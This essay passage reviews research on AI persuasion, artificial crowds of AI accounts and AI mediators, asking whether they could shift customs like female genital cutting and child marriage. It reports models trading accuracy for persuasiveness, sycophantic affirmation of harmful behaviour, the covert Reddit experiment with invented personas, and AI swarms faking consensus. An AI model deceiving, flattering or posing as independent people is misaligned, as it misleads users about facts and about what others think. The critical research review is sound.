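The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. In the 2025 experiments, models told to use facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Personalising the arguments added less than half a point. Models told to use deep canvassing, which means asking people about their own experiences and listening, were less persuasive than those told only to be as persuasive as possible.

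That last result need not count against Tostan's classes, where women in Malicounda changed their minds after comparing their own health problems. Those women were listening to neighbours who had been through the same thing, and a chatbot has no such experience to share.

The contest with human experts also suggests that the amount of information helps make AI persuasive. AI replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

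The evidence that conversation makes AI more persuasive is mixed. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interactive nor customised messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In the British experiments, however, conversations were 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. The British result probably deserves more weight because the samples were so large.

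Methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use information, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and sent that reply. This made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive and lowered their share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

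The researchers estimate that a system using every method at once would shift opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who started out opposed. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, and six or seven of them (30%) would be inaccurate, compared with about one in an average conversation.

The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told a model to invent information, it made more false claims but didn't persuade people any better. But listeners can't be relied on to notice false claims. In the contest with human experts, the share of false claims had almost no relation to whether people felt that their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05).

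A campaign against a custom has more to lose from an AI assistant's false statements than a political advertiser does. Tostan's participants had a year to test its advice on other subjects before anyone raised female genital cutting. A mother who notices that an assistant has said one false thing about childbirth or Islam may stop believing the true things it says, and opponents of the campaign could publicise the mistake.

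People also discount advice from a source they think is partisan. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT was less able to talk people out of misconceptions about economics when they saw it as politically biased. An assistant built abroad could face similar suspicion in The Gambia, where many people already see the campaign against cutting as an attack on their faith.

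### From opinions to actions

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether conversations also change behaviour. Nearly 15,000 British adults talked with a model for about seven minutes, and in some conversations the model tried to persuade them to sign a real petition. Signing required entering a name and email address on a separate website. The persuasive conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other.

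The methods that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Of eight strategies, supplying information about the issue was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at getting people to sign. Across conditions, effects on opinions and effects on signing were uncorrelated. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because one study had only 15 conditions and the other only eight, and all eight strategies raised signing by similar amounts, from 16 to 24 points.

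The more useful finding for customs is that opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among people who already had. Many parents who continue cutting or child marriage also dislike the practice, so an assistant might help them act on a view they already hold. But signing a petition takes a minute and the neighbours needn't know, whereas a family that gives up a custom alone puts its daughter's marriage prospects at risk.

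AI also did well at raising money. Participants in the contest with human experts could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a professional canvasser. About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

### A conversation about feminism

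The experiment closest in subject to these harmful customs was about feminism. Frantzi and colleagues asked 616 people in Britain to rate feminism from 0 (it has not gone far enough) to 10 (it has gone too far). Most then spoke aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group only recorded their own views. The researchers either told the model to hold one of these two positions or gave it no position.

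| Instruction to GPT-4o | Change in rating, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Feminism has not gone far enough | −0.96 |
| Feminism has gone too far | +0.38 |
| No position | −0.37 |

The model argued less well for the position that feminism has gone too far. It addressed the reasons given by only about a quarter of the users who disagreed with that position, compared with 83% of those who disagreed with the opposite one. Frantzi and colleagues suspect that training biased the model, though they accept that there may be fewer widely accepted arguments for one side. Some people may also have given the answer they thought was respectable.

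The experiment measured opinions straight after the conversation, so nobody knows how long the change lasted. The questions were about feminism in general and, as with the Saudi survey, people may feel differently about their own families.

### Chatbots against cutting and child marriage

Several organisations already run chatbots on related subjects. UNFPA, the UN's population agency, helped develop Just Ask, which answers questions from Indians aged 15 to 29 about sexual and reproductive health. Girls Not Brides, a network that campaigns against child marriage, has publicised Kemi, a WhatsApp chatbot that supports survivors in West Africa.

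Women's Media Center reports that the creators of another chatbot, Ask Aunty, gave it the manner of an experienced older woman. They chose medical terms over everyday ones because the word *khatan* makes cutting sound equivalent to male circumcision. This avoids one bias but may make the chatbot sound less like the women its users know. Tostan's classes, by contrast, drew on participants' own proverbs and songs.

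UNFPA–UNICEF's *Joint Programme on the Elimination of Female Genital Mutilation 2025 Annual Report* describes an AI tool, developed further with Google, that tracks online discussion of female genital cutting. It also describes plans to expand digital education. UNFPA's *Harnessing the power of AI* (2025) reports on a UN meeting in December 2025 where Iceland's representative said that AI could create safe spaces for difficult conversations. Burkina Faso's representative pointed out that cutting is most common where access to the internet and AI is most limited.

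There seems to be no published evidence that any of these chatbots has prevented a cutting or a child marriage, and no trial measuring whether users' attitudes to either practice changed. A chatbot may still be worth having if it gives a frightened girl accurate information or directs her to help, but that is a different aim from ending a custom.

### A change of mind that nobody sees

Suppose a mother values leaving her daughter uncut at 5, but expects to lose 0.1 for every 1% of her neighbours who would disapprove. She believes 80% would, so she expects to lose 8 and decides to have the girl cut. An assistant then convinces her that cutting is more dangerous than she had thought, which raises the value she places on leaving her daughter uncut from 5 to 7. That is still less than the 8 she expects to lose, so she doesn't change her decision.

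Now suppose the assistant has the same conversation with everyone in the village, and the share who would really disapprove falls to 40%. Her penalty for stopping would now be only 4. But each neighbour changed their mind alone and told nobody, so she still believes 80% would disapprove. Everyone else makes the same mistake, so the cutting continues.

The assistant has then created pluralistic ignorance, as Gavrilets and colleagues' model would predict. Village classes are slower and reach fewer people, but everyone in the room hears who agrees. The AI experiments measured people's own opinions and actions, so they can't show whether users' expectations of their neighbours also changed.

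Private persuasion can still be enough for people who follow a custom mainly because they believe in it, like some of the Burkinabè villagers. If some of them change their minds, others may notice and follow. In the earlier threshold example, where 30% of families always cut and 30% never do, the share not cutting settles at 50%. If private conversations moved 10% of all families from always cutting to never cutting, the share would settle at 67%. Ten points of that 17-point rise would come from the families who were persuaded, and the other seven from families who never spoke to the assistant.

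The advice can also spread if people share it. A mother might show a conversation to her husband, or a women's group might put questions to an assistant together. UNFPA Gambia reports that people in the country already use WhatsApp groups to discuss the risks of cutting and to warn the authorities when families take girls to Senegal. Unlike in a private chat, members of a group can see who else has read a message and how they reply. Sharing has dangers too. In the Bangladeshi film experiment, news of the tougher marriage law did the most harm when a father or family elder watched it with the mother.

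If everyone in a district knew that their neighbours consulted the same assistant and got the same answer, they might reasonably guess that opinion was changing. People who hear a radio programme can make that guess about other listeners, but somebody using an assistant at home can't unless its use is common knowledge. An assistant could also tell users what a survey of their own village had found, as the Saudi researchers did in Riyadh. It would need a real survey, because a model that makes many claims quickly might invent a figure, and the user would be unlikely to notice.

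### Influence that nobody intended

Most people who consult an assistant are not using one that a campaign has set up to persuade them. But GPT-4o shifted people's views on feminism when researchers gave it no position to argue for. The shift was 0.37 points on an 11-point scale, proportionally about as large as the pro-Harris model's effect on likely Trump voters.

Friends, relatives and local advisers tend to disagree, so their biases partly cancel out. An assistant with a consistent leaning pushes all its users the same way. That could weaken a harmful custom or a useful one, and the company that trained the assistant may not know about the leaning. So far this is extrapolated from a ten-minute experiment with a model that OpenAI has since retired, and nobody has shown that an assistant's default answers have changed a norm.

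Assistants that flatter people could leave them more attached to what they already think. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, cite research in which 11 AI models affirmed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described manipulative or harmful behaviour. An assistant might likewise affirm a parent's plans for a daughter's early marriage, though that research doesn't show this.

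In the feminism experiment, Frantzi and colleagues judged that the model flattered users, in the sense of not properly challenging them, in 87 to 98% of conversations, depending on its instructions. These users felt more agreement with the model and found it more persuasive, but their opinions changed no more than other users' did. However, only about 40 of the 452 conversations were free of flattery, and the researchers did not assign it at random. Their estimate is also imprecise enough that flattery could have changed opinions as much as the model's own leaning did.

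People may also carry habits from chatbots into their dealings with one another, which Gu and colleagues call "norm leakage". The best evidence comes from experiments by Tey and colleagues with 1,261 people. Everyone worked with the same GPT-4 model, but some thought it was a person. Those who knew it was an AI gave it more demanding instructions, and afterwards judged an unrelated person's work more harshly. The effect was small, at 0.24 standard deviations. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had knowingly worked with an AI would be the harsher judge about 57% of the time.

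Other experiments support the same conclusion. Gu and colleagues describe a study of 4,171 people in which playing an economic game with uncooperative bots made players less cooperative with humans afterwards. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, suggest that people may expect a machine to cooperate while feeling less obliged to cooperate in return. They describe an experiment in which bots were better than humans at getting partners to cooperate, but lost that advantage once partners knew they were bots.

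These effects were measured within a single experiment. The idea that years of giving assistants curt orders will make people ruder or less fair to one another is still a hypothesis. Some users may instead practise patience with a chatbot, or keep how they treat machines separate from how they treat people.

The last possibility is that people will influence one another less. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the possible harms of chatbots that people treat as friends or partners, as a hypothesis for others to test. It also cites a survey estimate that 52% of American teenagers use AI companions at least a few times a month. A four-week study cited by Gu and colleagues found that heavier users of AI socialised less with real people, but it had no comparison group without AI, and the reason may be that lonely people use chatbots more.

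Less influence from other people could sometimes be good. A girl in Meru whose friends called her a coward for being uncut might have been glad of a confidant outside the village. But people learn what their neighbours think by talking to them, and the Saudi men who talked least about women working were the ones who most underestimated support for it. If people discuss such subjects with a chatbot instead, misjudging neighbours' views could become more common, even while the chatbot is changing people's own views.

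## AI agents that look like a crowd

An assistant that persuades a mother in private may not affect what she believes about her neighbours, but a crowd of artificial accounts can change that belief without changing her own opinion of cutting. Suppose she values leaving her daughter uncut at 5 but expects to lose 8 by doing so, because she thinks 80% of her neighbours would disapprove. Then dozens of accounts that seem to belong to local parents write that they have stopped cutting. If she now thinks only 40% would disapprove, she expects to lose 4 and leaves her daughter uncut. But if the accounts are fake and 80% still disapprove, she will lose 8.

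The Saudi chart worked the same way, but its figure was true. A simulated consensus can weaken a custom or make it look more popular than it is.

### The same arguments from more voices

*Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the number of AI agents affects people's opinions, apart from what the agents say. In the study, 93 people discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents. Everyone heard the same arguments and knew that the agents were AI. People who disagreed with three agents moved about 0.5 points towards the agents' view on a six-point scale, while those who faced a single agent moved slightly away from its view.

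Participants also felt more pressure to agree with a group than with one agent. But five agents did not change minds more than three did, and more of the participants who faced five rejected the arguments. Three agents changed minds more than one did, though the difference was statistically significant for only one of the two topics.

Agreement among agents seems to influence people most on questions of fact. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026), 127 people in Britain and the United States joined group chats with three agents. When all three agents opposed a participant on a factual claim, the participant's opinion changed faster and further than when only one agent did so. On questions of value, such as policy preferences, the differences were smaller and less consistent.

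Customs involve questions of value, such as whether a good mother has her daughter cut, and questions of fact, such as how many neighbours still do so. An artificial crowd might have more influence on the questions of fact, but this is an inference, because neither experiment asked people what their neighbours did.

Some of Lee and Lee's participants also suspected that the agents were working together, especially when the agents sounded scripted, and became more attached to their own views. Even one dissenter can weaken a crowd's influence. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 348 people advice from AI models on predictions such as whether a defendant would reoffend. Each model was right 70% of the time. People relied too much on panels that agreed, but less so when one model disagreed. Likewise, an artificial majority should have less influence on a family that hears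 dissent from its own relatives.

### Agents that give to charity

*Multi-Agent Systems Shape Social Norms for Prosocial Behavior Change* (Feng, Song and colleagues, 2025) examined whether AI agents could create a norm of helping others. Participants read about Save the Children and chose how much of their pay to donate, up to $5. They then discussed donating with five AI agents that encouraged them to give, and chose again. Some participants talked with agents whose age, gender, ethnicity and occupation were similar to their own, and the rest talked with agents whose identities were different.

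| Measure | Agents like the participant (13 people) | Agents unlike the participant (16 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average donation before the chat | $0.23 | $0.16 |
| Average donation after the chat | $1.04 | $0.38 (marginally significant increase) |
| Share of people who raised their donation | 62% | 25% |
| Average rating of peer pressure to donate | 4.75 | 3.11 |

One participant explained, "I felt if others are doing it, I should do the same." The others were computer programs.

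The experiment was very small. Feng and colleagues report a significant difference between groups in the share of people who raised their donations, but an exact test, which suits such small groups better, gives *p* ≈ 0.07. No comparison group talked to one agent or to none, so the agents' arguments may have raised donations more than their number did. The study took about 28 minutes, and nobody checked later whether people remained more generous.

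It is also unclear what norm the participants learned. One question asked whether they felt pressure when "the agents in my group" were donating, so their answers may reflect what seemed polite in that chat rather than what they believed people do elsewhere.

The larger response to similar agents is plausible, because people care most about the opinions of others like them. It also suggests a limit on artificial crowds, since accounts trying to influence a village would have to pass for neighbours among people who already know each other.

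### When people and agents share a group

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people and agents developed a convention together. Groups of 24 described the same abstract shape over 40 rounds. In each round, the players met in random pairs, without knowing who was human, and saw how closely their descriptions matched. The table gives the average similarity of the final descriptions, where 1 means identical.

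| Agents in the group of 24 | Similarity of final descriptions | Who moved further towards the other side's wording |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | – |
| 3 | 0.75 | Agents (not significant) |
| 8 | 0.53 | People |
| 12 | 0.59 | People |
| 18 | 0.73 | People |

A few agents helped people agree on the kind of description a human would give, such as "a sitting rabbit". With 18 agents, the group agreed almost as well, but on a description that listed triangles and squares. People in that group were less satisfied with the final description than people in the group with three agents. Yet they had become more willing to copy partners they thought were AI, while people in groups with fewer agents had resisted copying such partners. This is a small-scale example of a norm that people follow without liking it.

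The exact shares mean little because Chen and colleagues appear to have run only one group for most of them, so one unusual group could have produced the dip in the middle. When they replaced the eight agents with a weaker model, the similarity rose from 0.53 to 0.73.

Telling people which members of a group are AI may not always protect them. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports an experiment in which three people and one programmed agent played ten rounds of a game where they could contribute to a common fund. Players saw only how the group had behaved overall. Their cooperation depended on the group's behavior, not on whether the fourth member was labeled as AI. People might respond to a count of likes in the same way, since it doesn't show who gave them.

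### How a minority can overturn a convention

Accounts that repeat one view and never change it resemble what researchers call a committed minority. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with 194 people in ten online groups. In each round, players met in random pairs and typed a name for a picture of a face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added confederates who always used the same alternative name.

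In five groups, the confederates made up at most 21% of the players, and on average only 6% of the others were using the new name at the end. In the other five groups, they made up 25 to 31%, and 72 to 100% of the others switched. One pair of groups differed by a single confederate, and most of the others switched only in the group with the extra one.

A minority can win this game because players judge what is common from a small sample. In the researchers' model, a player remembers roughly the last 12 encounters and uses whichever name was more common in them. If 25% of partners use the new name, it has about a 1.4% chance of appearing in at least seven of the 12. If 15% use it, the chance is about 0.07%. Players therefore switch about 20 times as often in the first case, and each switch makes the new name more common for everyone else. If people remember more encounters, the minority has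 to be larger, though still less than half.

Players in this game don't care which name wins, but *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020) studied players who earned more from one option than the other. The researchers divided 1,020 people into 54 groups, mostly of 20, who chose between blue and green. At first everyone earned more from blue, but one by one players began to earn more from green, until all of them did. Players paid a penalty if a randomly chosen partner had picked the other colour, and the penalty was largest for those who switched first.

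If *b* is the gain from choosing the better colour and *p* is the largest penalty, the tipping point in their model is

f = 0.5 − 0.5(b/p)

If green is worth 2 more than blue and the largest penalty is 10, the tipping point is 40%. The model predicts that groups will switch to green without help when the tipping point is below about 35%, but will usually stay with blue when it is higher. The model correctly predicted the outcome in 96% of groups.

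A group could therefore stay with blue after everyone had come to prefer green, even though all the players knew how preferences were changing. When players chose the penalties themselves, they set them too high, and the harmful norm persisted.

The people who started a change tended to be more tolerant of risk and to dislike conformity more than others did. Whoever goes first faces the largest penalty. An artificial account faces no penalty, which makes it attractive to a campaigner, but its example therefore doesn't show that people can safely abandon the custom.

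In other models, the same push towards a new norm can tip a population into adopting it, have little effect or cause a backlash (*Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale*, 2021). The result depends on how burdensome the behaviour is and on how people feel about doing more or less than others.

### Conventions among language models

Groups of language models can also develop conventions without people. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a version of the naming game with 24 copies of the same model. The copies met in pairs, where each chose one of ten letters, and they remembered their last five encounters. Nobody told them they belonged to a larger group, but each group settled on one letter, usually within about 15 rounds.

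Some groups developed a preference that no copy had shown at the start. Given a choice between Q and M, one of Meta's Llama models picked M 50.8% of the time in its first encounter, which is indistinguishable from chance. By the third encounter, it picked M 56% of the time, because copies reacted differently to the same mixed experience depending on which letter was involved. Testing one copy of a model therefore can't show which option many copies will favor once they interact.

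The share of agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2 to 67%, depending on the model and the letters. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast within one model, where 3% was enough to replace one convention with another but reversing the change took more than 63%. They also found that a population could sometimes reach a new convention more easily through an intermediate one, much as Somali families moved to Sunna when hardly any would have stopped cutting outright. Such shortcuts were uncommon, but they mean that a group of agents isn't necessarily stable just because it resists one challenge.

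These findings are about software agents, so they can't be used to estimate a village's tipping point. They could still matter for human norms if many accounts or assistants run on the same model. One hypothesis, not yet established, is that the agents might converge on a view nobody chose and that people might then mistake it for common opinion.

### From names to daughters

The marriage game shows why a tipping point from a naming game is a poor guide to when a custom will change. Suppose every family cuts its daughters, but a simulated consensus convinces them all that half have stopped. Not cutting then seems the better choice, so they all stop, and their false belief that others had stopped becomes true.

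If the accounts reach only 30% of families, which is below the tipping point, the families that stop cutting do worse than those that continue. Members of a Chinese pledge society could marry their daughters to one another's sons, but artificial accounts can't provide husbands for the daughters of families that stop.

Using fake accounts to defend an existing custom is safer for the people deceived than using them to end one, and probably easier. Suppose 45% of families have stopped cutting, which is enough for the rest to follow. If fake accounts make the figure look like 30%, families keep cutting and some that had stopped start again. The true figure then falls towards 30%, and nobody has an obvious reason to question the false one.

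The stakes also differ, because someone who picks the wrong name loses a little money and tries again in the next round, while parents can't undo a cutting. A campaign would also be mistaken to count artificial accounts towards a tipping point as if they were families.

People judge what is normal from the limited number of others they see, and this probably holds online too. There, someone who controls many accounts can easily change that sample.

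### The secret experiment on Reddit

In April 2025, the moderators of r/changemyview told its members that researchers from the University of Zurich had secretly used AI to argue with them. The forum has almost four million members, who post opinions and invite others to change their minds. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the AI accounts posted more than a thousand comments. The 13 accounts' invented identities included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. According to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*, another program searched users' profiles so the replies could appeal to them personally.

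PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* reports that the researchers' draft claimed the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as comments by people. This doesn't show how well AI would change a custom, because members of this forum ask to be persuaded, and some of the effect may have come from the invented experiences rather than the arguments. The experiment tested covert persuasion by accounts that seemed to be individual people, but not whether a false majority changes what people think others believe.

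The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only afterwards. One member said he felt violated because he had joined Reddit for its rule to "remember the human". The moderators complained to the university, asked for a public apology and said the results should not be published. They pointed out that OpenAI had studied the same kind of persuasion in a simulated version of the forum. The information scientist Casey Fiesler, quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Reddit suspended the experiment's accounts and announced formal legal demands.

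The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. They had a reasonable point about method, since paid volunteers who know they are being watched may not react as they would in an ordinary argument. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the university also defended the core of the study, but the team dropped it.

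### Swarms and their effects so far

A larger operation could coordinate many accounts. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Science*) describes swarms of AI agents that keep the same identities over time and pursue a shared goal. Older networks of automated accounts were easier to detect because they tended to repeat themselves. Agents in a swarm can each write differently and adapt to people's replies.

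AI agents that look like a crowd can mislead people who are reasoning sensibly. If a hundred parents have each decided that it is safe to leave a daughter uncut, their agreement is better evidence than one parent's opinion, but agreement among a hundred accounts controlled by one operator is no better than that operator's word. Readers who mistake the accounts for independent people will give their agreement too much weight.

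Schroeder and colleagues' best evidence on the effects of a real operation predates modern AI. In 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency used fake Twitter accounts to influence Americans. 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI can overcome the limits on cost and speed that held such operations back. This is plausible, but cheaper posts don't necessarily reach more people. The Russian case doesn't rule out an effect on norms, because people's beliefs about what others think could change while their own opinions and votes stay the same.

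Schroeder and colleagues do not estimate how often anyone has simulated consensus. Their recent examples include deepfakes in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. They also describe the pro-Kremlin Pravda network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites, apparently so that language models will learn from them. These examples show that people already use AI for propaganda, but not that doing so has changed a social norm.

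As a defence, Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms look for suspicious coordination instead of judging whether each post is true. Users could also choose to see labels on posts that probably come from a swarm. But real campaigns coordinate too. If women from twenty villages agreed to speak out against cutting on the same day, a detector might mistake them for a swarm.

Exposing fake accounts can also harm real campaigners. Schroeder and colleagues warn that people may accuse genuine users of being bots, and that some operators of fake accounts may welcome discovery because it spreads distrust. A family can at least see who attends a village declaration, but if it learns that last year's online supporters were fake, it has good reason to doubt this year's, even if they are real.

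## AI mediators that help a group deliberate

An AI mediator works with the opinions of a real group and might help its members discover that they agree, whereas fake accounts mislead people about what others think. This is the use of AI closest to the discussions Senegalese villages held before their public declarations. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built to help people with opposing views write a statement they could all endorse. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it on British political questions in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024).

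### How the Habermas Machine works

About five people take part, and they never talk to one another. Each has five minutes to write a short paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these paragraphs. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, based on what that person wrote. The system treats these predictions as votes and shows the group the drafts that do best.

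The people then rank those drafts themselves. Each person privately criticises the winner, and the system uses the criticisms to produce revised statements in the same way. The group ranks these, then chooses between the original winner and the best revision. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

The vote-counting rule favours compromise. Suppose five Somali parents consider three statements about cutting.

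| Parents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Keep infibulation | Allow only Sunna | Stop all cutting |
| Two | Stop all cutting | Allow only Sunna | Keep infibulation |
| One | Allow only Sunna | Stop all cutting | Keep infibulation |

"Allow only Sunna" beats each of the other statements by three votes to two, so it wins under the Schulze method, one of the rules the system can use. Only one parent ranked it first, and it would have come last if only first choices counted. A mediator that looks for common ground could therefore lead a divided village to a milder form of cutting. Change in Somalia may stop at that point.

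The system also does not check facts or judge whether a view is harmful. If everyone in a group wanted to keep infibulation, the system would probably write them a clear statement in favour of it.

### What the experiments found

In all, 5,734 British adults took part. The researchers compared the system with human mediators by forming 75 groups of six and making one member of each the mediator. They trained these mediators and promised them a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. The groups preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and the person's 44%. The AI's lead was modest, and the human mediators were amateurs. Outside raters found the AI's statements clearer than the mediators' but no fairer in how they summarized the group's views.

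The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the share of a group on one side of a question and the share on the other. This gap grew by about eight percentage points on average. One person changing sides in a group of five moves the gap by 40 points, so the average effect was equivalent to roughly one person changing sides for every five groups. Agreement did not rise among another 372 people who only read and rated one another's opinions. But views also converged when a group preferred the human mediator's statement, so the procedure may matter more than the AI.

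On average, the minority made up 29% of a divided group. Their views received 29% of the weight in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Even so, opinion moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

The researchers also ran an online assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population. The share who wanted to make it easier for asylum seekers to enter rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit did not change. They found no significant link between slanted statements and changes of opinion, though their estimate was too imprecise to rule one out.

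### Facilitators that join the conversation

Later experiments have mostly tested AI facilitators that join a live group chat. Two of these experiments used a "hidden profile" task, in which each person has different information and the group can find the best answer only by pooling it. Pluralistic ignorance is a similar problem, since each family knows its own opinion of a custom but not its neighbours'.

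*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) reports a trial in which 1,475 people, in 281 groups, had to choose a city for a sporting event. A GPT-4o facilitator got groups to share more information, but neither it nor a human facilitator significantly improved their decisions.

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, had better results with 138 three-person groups choosing a job candidate. Their facilitator summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued against a choice when the group seemed to be agreeing too fast. The share of groups in which all three people chose the right candidate rose from 33% to 57%.

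Part of this gain may have come from members agreeing more often rather than using information better. Groups earned a bonus only if everyone chose correctly, and members of groups with a facilitator were much more likely to vote the same way. When the facilitator wrote to each person privately, groups did just as well without sharing significantly more of their private information.

Sharing a fact about a job candidate also carries no risk, but a mother who says she opposes cutting may face gossip or worse. A facilitator that gets strangers to share information may therefore not get her to speak in front of her neighbours. The Habermas Machine suits such subjects better because participants write their paragraphs in private.

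### A consultation in Kentucky

In early 2025 Warren County, Kentucky, asked residents what they wanted for the future of the Bowling Green area. People posted ideas anonymously on Polis, a website where participants vote on one another's statements. Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) reports that nearly 8,000 residents contributed about 4,000 ideas and more than a million votes over a month. An AI tool from Google's Jigsaw unit sorted the results into 12 topics and 70 subtopics. Gizmodo's *A Kentucky Town Experimented With AI. The Results Were Stunning* reports that, according to the county's chief executive, an ordinary town hall meeting on these subjects drew 23 people.

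The consultation influenced official planning. The Warren County Planning Commission's *Summer 2026 Newsletter* (2026) describes the vision document published that April as the basis for a new comprehensive plan. But community leaders also helped write the document, so it is hard to tell how much the residents' votes changed it.

In March 2024, Taiwan's digital ministry brought together 447 citizens to discuss false information and deepfakes online in groups. Audrey Tang, then the minister, says a language model combined the groups' ideas into a package that more than 85% of participants were happy with, and that all the resulting laws had passed by July. But Taipei Times (2024) reports widespread anger about fraud, which might have produced new laws anyway.

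Both governments asked people what public bodies should do. Getting a village to give up a custom is harder, because each family has to change its own behaviour and trust the others to do the same.

### What a village would still need

An AI mediator could help with the early stages of that change. It could let a young mother give her opinion before an elder or imam has spoken, and help a village draft a declaration. It could also accurately measure what people think. At the Somali meetings, announcing the result of an anonymous vote was enough to reduce infibulation.

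A group statement does not replace a count of how many families will stop cutting. Everyone might approve "We all want to protect our daughters" without any family learning how many others will stop. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a statement could also record where a group disagrees. For a custom such as cutting, a record of disagreement would often be more useful than a statement everyone can accept.

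This fits a common criticism of the Habermas Machine. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher the system is named after, did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández similarly objects that the design overvalues agreement and reduces people to producing and rating opinions in private.

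Privacy makes it easier to be honest, but it also means that nobody makes a visible promise. In the marriage game, the other families follow if 45% stop cutting but not if only 30% do. Suppose 45 of 100 families privately endorse a statement against cutting, but a third of them don't act on it. The 30 families that do stop are worse off than those that continue, so they have reason to resume cutting.

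Village programmes have several ways to prevent this. Tostan's participants spent more than a year together before discussing cutting, whereas most of the British groups met for about an hour. The people of Keur Simbara consulted relatives in ten villages, whose agreement mattered because their children might marry one another. Near the Gambian border, a village committee fined a family for breaking its agreement. Tessler and Evans's team acknowledge that people who never meet may not build the trust needed to carry out their agreements.

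A village could combine the two approaches by using an AI mediator for private discussion and then holding its own meetings and declaration. Nobody seems to have published a trial of this for cutting or child marriage, and the British results can't show whether it would work.

### Who chooses the question and who is missing

Whoever writes the question decides much of what a group can agree on. "Should our village stop cutting?" is likely to lead to a different statement than "How can we make cutting safer?" Palomo Hernández points out that in the British experiments, a language model drafted the questions and the designers removed those likely to provoke offensive comments. They might well have removed a question about cutting for that reason.

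An open question gives the organisers less control, but it doesn't guarantee that people will raise a taboo subject. The women of Malicounda had never discussed their health problems until a facilitator brought up cutting, and even then they refused to talk for several days.

The people most affected may also be missing. A five-year-old girl can't take part in a discussion about whether to cut her. Adults who can't read or write would need a spoken version. Tessler and Evans's team also warn that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who don't use standard English. Bowling Green Daily News reports in *BG 2050* that the organisers in Kentucky collected no demographic information, so they could not easily tell who was absent.

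Inviting people at random doesn't fully solve this. Participedia reports that organisers of the Taiwanese consultation texted 200,000 random phone numbers and received 1,760 valid responses. Using AI may also keep some people away, which Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) call an "AI penalty" in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that survey respondents were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI.

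*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how 18 language models summarised 3,000 opinions from Americans and found that they tended to under-represent minority positions. The Habermas Machine did better in small groups, perhaps because it predicts how each person would rank draft statements and lets people criticise the result.

The problem could get worse as more people take part. Tessler and Evans's team suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table and then combining the tables' statements in stages. Suppose 30% of residents want to end a custom and are spread among the tables at random. They would be a majority at about five tables. If each table's statement included only the majority view, about 5% of the statements entering the next stage would support ending the custom.

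*Habermolt* (2026) proposes that people delegate deliberation to AI representatives, because reading and replying to others takes so much time. But *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found that groups of language models can appear to agree more than people do. A mother would also learn little about what her neighbours will do from agreement between AI representatives.

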